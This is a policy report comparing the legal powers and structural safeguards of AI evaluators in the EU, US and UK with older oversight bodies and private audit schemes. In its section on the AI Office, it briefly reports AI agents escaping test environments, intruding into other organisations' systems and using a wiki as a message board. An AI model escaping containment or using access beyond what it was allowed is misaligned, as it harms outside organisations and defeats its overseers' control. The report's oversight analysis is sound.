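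A legal mandate can have several parts, each addressing a different problem. Compelled access means a developer can no longer punish a harsh report by withholding its next model. A right to publish lets the evaluator release a report without approval from an official in its host agency who has a service to launch. A duty to report stops the evaluator from choosing to stay silent. The power to order changes or impose fines matters when a developer wants to ignore a finding. Protection from dismissal or abolition stops the government from punishing the evaluator afterwards.

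Lawmakers can grant some of these and leave out others. The EU has given its AI Office strong powers over developers, but the articles on evaluation and enforcement do not require it to publish its findings. The main American bill would establish the center in law but leave its work largely unchanged.

### How the EU's powers work

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to developers since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission normally starts by asking the developer questions and can go as far as taking a model off the market.

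Article 91 lets the Commission require a developer to supply documents and other information that show whether it is complying. Each request must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act also allows an evaluation to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. An alert from the Act's scientific panel can prompt such an evaluation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing and demand access to the model, including its source code.

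*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the tests. AISI wanted the same guarantee but can get it only if a developer agrees.

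The regulation also requires the Commission, before appointing an outside expert, to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the two have had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. Developers can object to an expert they think is unsuitable. But nobody has to consider whether the Commission itself has a stake in the result.

After an evaluation, the European Commission can ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk if the tests have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter.

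A developer that ignores one of these measures risks a fine, even though the Act calls them "requests". According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose the same fines on a developer that refuses access to a model or gives misleading information.

The developer has at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Even before it opens a case, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears, on first examination, to have broken the Act.

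### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission did not expect to use these powers often. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* called technical discussions with developers "a first tool of choice". The Commission planned to continue these discussions after August and to use formal powers if they were not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August (24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 29 August according to Mondaq). Some requests concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal discussions. Others concerned safety, including developers' use of outside testers and their monitoring of models after release.

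The Commission did not name the companies that received the safety questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that some developers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). This is a sensible way to use a small staff, since only a little over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 employees work in its safety unit, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports. But a company on good terms with the office may then avoid formal questions that a less cooperative one has to answer.

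The powers may have had some effect before the Commission could use them. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, while Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without discussing access (iTnews, *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*). The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that once its powers took effect, the Commission would make sure it got access to Anthropic's Mythos if necessary (IAPP, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

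Anthropic may have cooperated because the Commission could by then compel it to. But the US government had blocked foreigners' access to Mythos 5 that summer, so the timing may have depended more on US policy than on the AI Act.

The first serious test of the powers came when AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, Regnier would not say when the report had arrived, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly.

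In November Virkkunen admitted to journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. It had received reports from the companies but had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, and a reporting duty can't produce information they don't have.

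In December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially, it had still "only sent requests for information". If so, four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not yet demanded access to either company's models under Article 92 or requested any measures from them. That is not long for a regulator, and it may still do either.

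A case against the companies could fail because the Act exempts some research activities, and the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. But Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. If the exemption applies, the Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release, when an evaluator's findings could do the most good.

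The AI Office also has a conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, which promotes the use of AI in Europe and supports European developers. Virkkunen oversees both this work and the enforcement of the Act. Her department probably has less reason to protect OpenAI than to protect a European developer such as France's Mistral. But the EU needs good relations with the United States, and Bloomberg warned that proceedings could worsen tensions with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

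### America's executive order

No statute backs the American center, CAISI. The closest thing to a federal testing mandate is President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing, which gives the government up to 30 days with a model. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), states that its testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. It gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and does not name CAISI.

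An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough for AISI's usual procedure but may be too short for the most serious cases, especially if the developer delivers the model late.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and noted that the order relied on existing budgets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director helps set the standard for extra scrutiny and then decides which models meet it, without outside experts to catch mistakes.

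A president can also cancel an executive order at any time. Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The five Democratic senators who complained in August about the administration's secrecy argued that a rigorous testing process "requires a statutory framework", MeriTalk reported.

### Two bills for the American center

The more modest proposal, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's existing work into law. The House Science Committee considered it in the last week of June 2026. Some members tried to add more money, but a procedural rule limited them to $20 million, twice the center's regular annual allocation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the center could then do roughly what it does now, only "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

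The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. The center would license private organisations to audit AI models and would oversee their work. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft would also override some state laws on AI, which most Democrats thought went too far. By July the dispute had almost ended the draft's chances in that Congress, although its sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately.

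| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Funding for the center | $20 million | $100 million |
| Location | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| New role | None; it would put existing work into law | Licensing and overseeing private auditors |
| Progress by July 2026 | Considered in committee | Not introduced |

Congress has until its term ends on 3 January 2027 to pass either proposal. Bills it hasn't passed by then lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them in the new Congress elected in November. Transformer had suggested that lawmakers might return to the draft's plan for the center after the elections.

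The study in the smaller bill most directly addresses the host agency's conflict of interest. It would cover moving the center to another Commerce office or making it a separate agency within the department. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon instead, partly because Commerce's main purpose is to promote economic growth. The Pentagon would be a strange choice for reducing dependence, given its own reliance on developers and its dispute with Anthropic.

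Putting the center into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish. It would not necessarily have prevented the halt in publications, because officials could still tell a permanent office to keep its reports private. To prevent that, Congress would have to require the center to publish.

### Can Congress protect the evaluator's director?

Congress has often tried to protect officials by allowing the president to dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection was unconstitutional for commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission. The majority overruled a 1935 precedent, reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who exercise it.

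In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to affect dozens of similar agencies. On the same day, the Court upheld for-cause removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's distinct history. An AI evaluator founded in 2023 is very unlikely to qualify for the same exception.

Under the ruling, Congress may have to choose between giving an evaluator power over developers and protecting its head from removal at will. In the majority's view, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties", for example by making binding rules or suing companies. The head of an evaluator that could fine developers or block their models would therefore probably have to be removable at will. An office that only tests models and writes reports has a better argument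 that it exercises little executive power, but it has less influence over developers. The licensing role in the Great American AI Act could weaken that argument.

The Court did not decide whether Congress can restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a superior who answers to the president. The center's director might be one, since the job is several levels below the Commerce Secretary. Earlier rulings let Congress restrict the removal of some inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* has put those rulings in doubt, and possibly also the job protection of ordinary civil servants.

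The White House removed Collin Burns, the center's new director, after four days. Congress could give the next director a fixed term by law, but a court might strike that down if the job came with enforcement powers. The same doubt now applies to the oil spill commission's plan for an offshore safety director with a term of five or six years.

Congress still has other ways to limit a president's influence. It could require the Senate to confirm the director, or put the agency under a board that can act only if some of its members come from the other party. The Court has also never objected to general rules about how agencies must do their work, so a duty to publish test results within a set time would probably be easier to defend in court than a rule protecting the person who signs them. The duty would also remain in force if the director were dismissed, although a replacement chosen for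 loyalty might write a milder report.

### Britain's missing statute

AISI has no statutory powers, though the government has planned to give it some. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AISI, said that legislation would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which operates with some independence from ministers.

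The current government has since moved AISI closer to the Prime Minister instead. The plans its AI minister announced in October 2026 included no new regulatory powers or timetable, as the Ada Lovelace Institute complained.

Parliament could protect an evaluator more easily than Congress could. Britain has no equivalent of the *Slaughter* ruling, so an act could give AISI's director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal. It could also give the institute a budget set by Parliament and a right to publish. A later Parliament could repeal the act, but only by voting in public, whereas Burnham's government moved AISI out of its old department by an administrative decision.

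Access would be harder to secure by law. The leading developers are American, and the White House has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI. A British law could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, but this would not cover models not yet offered there. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments might also give up the British market to stay on good terms with Washington. The EU can set the same condition for a much larger market.

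The three evaluators' legal positions compare as follows:

| | EU AI Office | The American center | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it compel access? | Yes, to models that the AI Act covers | No | No |
| Must it publish its findings? | Not under the articles on evaluation and enforcement | No | No |
| Can it order changes or impose fines? | Yes, through the Commission | No | No |
| What could end its work? | A new EU law could remove the powers, and the Commission can reorganise the office | An executive decision | A ministerial decision |

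### Unused powers and secret findings

The AI Act allows but does not require the Commission to demand a model, request measures or impose a fine, so someone still has to decide that a finding is worth acting on. The Office of Thrift Supervision could give Washington Mutual orders but rarely did, and the head of Britain's Serious Fraud Office had a statutory right to decide the BAE case himself but gave in to Saudi Arabia's threat.

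The power to compel access could even make an evaluator's host more cautious. In the earlier invented example, the agency published under compelled access because the benefit was 10 and the remaining expected loss, to its host, was only 6. But a legal demand may anger a developer or its government more than an informal request. If using the power doubled the chance of damage to the host's interests, the expected loss would rise to 12 and the agency would stay silent again. The Commission could face a choice like this if it expected Washington to retaliate over trade.

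An evaluator with the legal power to compel access no longer has to fear losing a model, but its dependence on developers may instead affect its earlier decision about whether to demand the model at all. Outsiders may find a decision not to demand a model harder to detect than a suppressed report, because without a test there are no results to leak.

A law can also require an evaluator to keep secrets. Experts who test models for the Commission must keep sensitive information confidential, and the Commission generally may not disclose business secrets from its fining proceedings. The Commission can override a company's claim of secrecy if the public interest is strong enough, but it must first give the company at least a week to object. Confidentiality matters because a developer that has to hand over its model's weights needs to know they won't reach a competitor. But a company could also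 try to label an embarrassing test result a business secret.

Trump's order would let the government accept "nondisclosure requirements" in return for early access. If Congress later wrote similar terms into a compulsory scheme, American testers could learn much more about new models without telling the public anything. AISI has no statutory powers, but it published its account of the July incident a week after discovering it.

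### The case for voluntary testing

Voluntary arrangements can be faster. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after its release, without having to consult a board or show that earlier answers had been inadequate. Voluntary arrangements can also adapt as models change, while a legislature might take years to correct a law that described the wrong kind of test. The EU passed the Act in 2024, but the Commission adopted its detailed rules on evaluations less than two weeks before its powers took effect.

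Developers may also speak more openly to an evaluator that can't punish them. An engineer who is unsure why a model misbehaved can tell AISI so, but admitting the same uncertainty in reply to a formal European request could create evidence for a fine of up to 3% of the company's turnover. The lawyers writing for Mondaq advise companies to review their answers thoroughly before sending them. This should make the answers more accurate, but probably also slower and less frank.

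A cooperative developer can give an evaluator more than a law might be able to require. AISI has tested models before release, read GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought in full and published the results of tests the developer had allowed. If the AI Act's research exemption covers unreleased models, the Commission may have no right to see some of the models AISI tests by agreement.

An evaluator can rely on these advantages only while the developer wants to cooperate. A company is much more likely to be frank about a flaw it intends to fix than about one that could delay a profitable release. Voluntary access also didn't protect AISI from the White House's request to withhold new models.

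An evaluator could combine the two approaches by testing with developers' consent and using compulsion only when they refuse. The Commission does something similar, preferring technical discussions and keeping its formal powers in reserve. This approach works only if developers believe the Commission would use those powers against a company that Europe needs, and as of December 2026 the Commission had not yet had to show that it would.

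## Which safeguards let an evaluator inside a dependent agency report bad news?

A law can let an evaluator demand access to a model, but an official still has to use that power against a company the government may need. Structural safeguards are rules on funding, appointment, removal, reporting and location that make it harder to punish or silence an evaluator for reporting problems.

Four American bodies have tried different combinations of these rules. Three published harsh findings about companies the government relied on. Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut the staff of one, dismissed members of another and disbanded the third. Congress broke up the fourth, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974.

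### A weapons tester inside the Pentagon

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs a Pentagon office, known as DOT&E, that judges whether new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The office is in a similar position to an AI evaluator inside a department that buys AI, because the Pentagon wants the weapons soon and often has only one company to buy them from. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

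The law guards against many of the ways a department might silence its own tester. The president appoints the director with the Senate's approval and can dismiss them, but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, can take concerns to the Secretary without anyone's approval, and is entitled to any departmental records the job requires, according to the copy of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*.

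The director's annual report goes to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, so the Secretary can't edit it before legislators see it. The armed services may comment on a draft, but the director sets the deadline and can publish without their comments. The report must discuss any required tests that the services skipped or changed. A related law bars a contractor's employees from running operational tests on a weapon they worked on, according to PolicyRisk.

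In its fiscal year 2025 report, DOT&E found that the military had received no combat-capable F-35s with the latest upgrade, TR-3 (The Aviationist, *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025*, 2026). Only Lockheed Martin makes the F-35, so the Pentagon had a reason to protect the company.

DOT&E published this finding ten months after Hegseth cut its staff. On 27 May 2025 he cut the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, ended its contractor support within a week, and appointed a new acting director. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he described the work he was ending as redundant and not required by law. He claimed the changes would save more than $300 million a year and did not mention any test result.

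The size of the cut depends on what is counted. The office had 94 people in post before the cut, including 12 from the military, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so it lost about half of them. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to the Warren letter, which cites Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

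The letter also says that the number of weapons programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 173 as the number before the cut, but also reports that about 90 came off the list.) Some programmes had ended or merged, and staff decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, says the Army's new rifle was among the programmes removed.

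GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. An office without staff able to identify faults cannot report them, even if nobody suppresses its findings. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying weapons, and its staff worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid tests (Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026)).

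In December 2025 Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But in the same act, Congress also required the director to make sure that testing supports the aims of the Pentagon's buying system. That second requirement could mean anything from testing earlier to avoiding results that delay a purchase.

The F-35 finding suggests that the cuts weakened the office's ability to test more than they weakened the rules on reporting. If Congress gave the American AI evaluator the same rights to report but let the Commerce Secretary decide its size, the evaluator could lose some of its ability to test in a similar way.

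### Accident investigators outside the ministry

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. It began as part of the Transportation Department, which also houses the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 took the board out of the department so that it could criticise the FAA without answering to the same Secretary. The board can make recommendations but can't ground an aircraft or fine anyone.

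In June 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing for the door plug that blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight the year before, and criticised the FAA's oversight of the company. The board relies on manufacturers' engineers during investigations, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well. But it usually investigates after an accident has become public, when a manufacturer would look terrible if it refused to help. An AI evaluator asking for an unreleased model has less leverage because few people would notice a refusal.

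The 1974 act allows the president to remove a board member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". But President Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025 without giving a reason, according to Democracy Forward, the legal group that represents him. The Senate voted 50–45 in February 2026 to replace Brown with John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Confirms Trump's Nominee to Replace Fired NTSB Democrat* (2026)). Brown's dismissal seems to have had more to do with political control than industry pressure, but his replacement comes from a company the board may have to investigate.

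The White House dismissed another member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, alleging misconduct. Inman called his dismissal a "political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *Trump fires NTSB member who calls it a 'political hit job'*). It left the board short of members with more than 1,000 investigations open.

Brown is challenging his dismissal in court, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump* lists the case as ongoing. The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling has weakened his position, but *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, an analysis by the law firm Paul, Weiss, notes that the Court left open whether every function of an independent agency counts as executive. That question matters for the NTSB because, unlike the Federal Trade Commission, it neither makes rules nor sues companies. Brown's term ends on 31 December 2026, so even if he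 wins, he would get little of it back. A win would still help an AI evaluator that only tests and reports, because Congress could then protect its director from dismissal with more confidence.

### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also regulated its safety. In 1957, when the nuclear industry barely existed, the commission published a study estimating that a severe reactor accident could kill thousands of people. By the mid-1960s, companies were ordering reactors. An update to the study then produced even worse estimates, and the commission kept the results from the public until 1973. Other things had also changed since 1957, but an agency that wants an industry to grow has more to lose from an adverse finding as the industry becomes larger.

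In 1974 Congress made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission responsible for nuclear safety and gave the promotion of nuclear power to another agency, whose work later passed to the Department of Energy. That split has lasted more than 50 years, compared with about 15 for the administrative split between offshore leasing and safety. But the staff brought their habits with them, and after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator.

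Moving the American AI evaluator out of the Commerce Department could have the same limit, because the testers might keep the habits they formed there and would probably ask the same people at developers for models.

### The board that criticised Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and private experts, investigated major hacking incidents for the Department of Homeland Security. It was based on a presidential order rather than a statute, and it could not compel evidence.

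In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the break-in "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, and only because it had paid extra for the necessary logs.

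The board also criticised Microsoft for not promptly correcting a false public explanation, published in September 2023, of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft admitted to the board in November that the explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. An AI evaluator that found a developer's safety claim false would have to publish the same kind of finding.

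Microsoft's products were essential to the government, yet the board published one of the harshest official reports on a major supplier in recent years. The board had some advantages over an AI evaluator. The break-in was already public, Microsoft cooperated fully, and the board's private members did not depend on the department for their careers. However, experts from industry can have conflicts of their own, particularly if they work for a competitor.

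In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory boards, including this one, which was then investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The dismissals were too broad to suggest that Microsoft was behind them. But a presidential order had created the board, so it had no protection when a new president lost interest in it, and AISI could disappear in much the same way.

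### Protecting the budget and the director

An evaluator with its own budget doesn't have to ask a host agency for money after criticising one of the agency's suppliers. The president's budget must list DOT&E's funding separately, but Hegseth still cut it by almost 80%, according to the Warren letter. A separate line lets legislators see a cut, but only a minimum set in law can prevent one, and the legislature must still provide the money.

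A host agency also provides things that don't appear in the evaluator's budget. DOT&E lost some of its secure rooms, which made it harder for staff to work on classified programmes. When its contractor support ended, it had trouble getting test data for about two months because an outside research organisation held the data. A separate AI evaluator would need its own computers, secure rooms and lawyers. On a budget of $10 million a year, paying for these could leave less money for testers.

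Fixed terms protect a director from dismissal for one unwelcome report, but they also make it harder to replace a bad director. In the United States, after *Slaughter*, courts are less likely to strike down a duty to explain a dismissal to Congress than a ban on dismissals. The duty is weak, since a president can always give a reason. It might still have helped Brown, who was given no reason, and it would put any false reason on record.

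### Getting findings to legislators and the public

When an evaluator reports directly to the legislature, a minister who needs a developer is not the only one who learns of a problem with that developer's model. DOT&E's law requires that the Secretary and Congress receive reports at the same time. This matters because if the Secretary received a report weeks earlier, officials would have time to argue about the wording or arrange for a more flattering account to appear first.

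Legislators can also have partners to protect. The oil industry, for example, got Congress to intervene against the industry's regulator. Legislators also leak information, and a developer may show an evaluator less of an unreleased model if it expects a committee to receive the results. A confidential briefing before release and a full report afterwards might be a sensible compromise.

DOT&E's law requires the director to send Congress an unclassified version of a restricted report, but it doesn't require anyone to put that version online. On 30 July 2026 the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, which has archived copies. An anonymous defense official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved the reports to a network for authorised staff, although people with the old addresses could still open many of them.

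The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered public information and find weaknesses in American weapons, according to Kurs' *Pentagon hid weapons test reports for 25 years because of AI*. This could be a reason to write future reports more carefully, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones, which any serious adversary will already have copied. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

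A law could avoid the problem by requiring an AI evaluator to publish its report within a set time, perhaps 60 days after a model's release. It could list the few things the evaluator may leave out, such as attack instructions or a developer's trade secrets, and require it to note each omission. It could also copy DOT&E's rule on comments, so that a developer could correct errors in a draft but not delay or veto it.

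The Pentagon's duty to report skipped tests could also be adapted for AI evaluators. Each year, an evaluator could publish a list of the models it requested but did not receive, and of those it had to test without the access it wanted. Developers would then find it harder to avoid scrutiny by quietly withholding a model, and readers would know what a missing report meant.

An evaluator with a duty to publish can lose access to models, because a developer under a voluntary agreement can avoid a bad report by declining the test. The duty therefore works best when developers are also required to give access. The risk may be smaller than evaluators fear, though, since AISI was still receiving new models after its awkward reports of 2026.

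### Testers' careers and second opinions

A cooling-off period stops staff from moving directly between an evaluator and a company it tests. The rule against contractors' employees testing their company's weapons serves a similar purpose. By law, contractors who helped develop a weapon may also advise on its tests only if officials issue a written waiver, which the department's Inspector General reviews.

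A strict version of these rules would make hiring much harder for government AI evaluators. The people who best understand the newest models often work for developers, and they might never join the government if they could not return to industry for two years after leaving. The evidence from banks also gives little support to a long ban, since the states whose examiners most often left for finance were the least lenient. A narrower rule would bar testers from evaluating their former employer's models for a year or two, and from negotiating for a job with a company while testing its model. Even this rule could be difficult to apply in a small office where only one or two people know how to run a particular test.

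Another way to attract specialists is to put the testing in a federally funded research centre, a private non-profit organisation that works mainly for the government. Such a centre could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, which proposes one for the Commerce Department.

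Research centres could also provide a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to assess the NSA's secret standards for hacking ability. The centres don't take money from the developers whose models they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The federation admits that another assessor would take time and money but thinks the cost would be manageable.

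A research centre that is independent of the developers still depends on the government. DOT&E got much of its technical support from one such centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses, until Hegseth's memo ended contractor support with a week's notice. A centre that relied on the Pentagon for contracts might hesitate to contradict the NSA, which is part of the same department.

A second evaluator in another country wouldn't have this problem. Britain's AISI can already repeat some American tests, and an American agency would take a bigger risk in softening a report if a British one might contradict it. But each additional tester adds a place a model could leak from, and the US government can ask developers to shut out a foreign tester, as it did in September.

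### Private auditors: who chooses and who pays?

Private testing, which some people hope will avoid the host agency's conflict of interest, may only make evaluators depend on a client instead of a department. In Gujarat, auditors reported far more pollution once researchers assigned them to factories and paid them from a central fund.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) comes closest to the Gujarat arrangement. In it, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh call for Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors and assign one to each audit. Companies would pay fees towards the system instead of hiring an auditor themselves, so an auditor who wrote a harsh report would have much less reason to worry about losing the client.

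The fee would be optional, however, whereas the factories in Gujarat had to be audited. Developers that expected a bad result could stay out, so those that joined would probably have the least to hide. If customers or insurers came to expect an audit from the clearinghouse, they might pressure the others to join.

The clearinghouse would also be a federal body. Garcia and Siegel Singh designed it partly in response to *Slaughter*, because they expect the ruling to erode agencies' ability to judge technical questions neutrally. But if the president can dismiss the clearinghouse's head, officials could influence which auditors it accredits and which companies they examine. Assigning auditors by lot, as in Gujarat, would make this harder, but it would sometimes send an auditor to a model they don't know well.

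A pooled fund could separate the auditor's pay from the client without a new federal body. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that an independent non-profit run such a fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and set criteria for who may carry out assessments. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend accreditation and a broker between outside evaluators and developers. Either plan would still need developers to provide access to their models.

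*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by fathomai, describes another proposal, which would leave more to the market. The government would set safety standards, and licensed private organisations would compete to check whether AI systems met them. Companies would opt in to earn a trusted label and more legal certainty. If companies could also choose their verifier, competition might reward the most lenient one, a risk that also arose when savings banks could choose their regulator. The government would have to check some of the verifiers' work itself and be willing to withdraw licences.

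In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. With access that no government tester has, an embedded evaluator could watch a model develop over months, ask engineers about odd results and notice a problem long before release.

But an embedded evaluator is there at the developer's invitation. Working beside the developer's engineers every day may also make it harder to write a report that harms them, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing's employees suggests. A useful arrangement would need a contract that the developer could not end because of a finding, and a right to publish or to inform the government without the developer's approval. Preferably, someone other than the developer would choose and pay the evaluator.

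The White House accord of September 2026 also includes external auditors, but companies signed it voluntarily. The administration has not said how it will monitor whether they comply, according to the Associated Press. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as companies usually do for their financial accounts, the accord will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Financial auditors at least have an independent board that inspects their work and laws that punish false reports.

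A compulsory audit, such as Illinois has adopted, means the developer cannot choose to go without one. But the old system in Gujarat was also compulsory, and the auditors still invented readings. A mandate does little for an auditor's independence unless it also stops the developer from choosing and paying the auditor.

Private audits could weaken public testing. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, told the Associated Press that the government's testers have an "unclear mission" if developers also set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms. A government might use private audits as a reason to spend less on its own testers. It could instead have those testers repeat a sample of the audits without warning, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

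### Matching the safeguard to the dependence

The safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budget with a legal minimum | On the host agency for money | On developers for models, and on the legislature for funding |
| Fixed term, or a duty to explain a dismissal | On ministers or the president for the director's job | On developers for models and expertise |
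| Move out of the host agency | On an agency that buys from developers or promotes them | On developers for models, and on the government for support |
| Direct reports to the legislature | On the host agency to pass on findings | On developers for voluntary access, and on legislators who may have companies to protect |
| Publication by default, with narrow redactions | On officials' and developers' permission to publish | On developers for access, unless the law compels it |
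| Cooling-off periods and recusal | On developers as testers' past or future employers | On developers for technical help, perhaps more than before if specialists stay away |
| Second evaluator | On a single office's judgement | On the same developers, and on the same government if it funds both |
| Clearinghouse that assigns and pays auditors | On the developer as the auditor's client | On developers' willingness to join, and on the officials who run the clearinghouse |
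| Evaluators embedded in the developer | On developers' summaries of their own work | On the developer for continued access, and for pay if it funds them |
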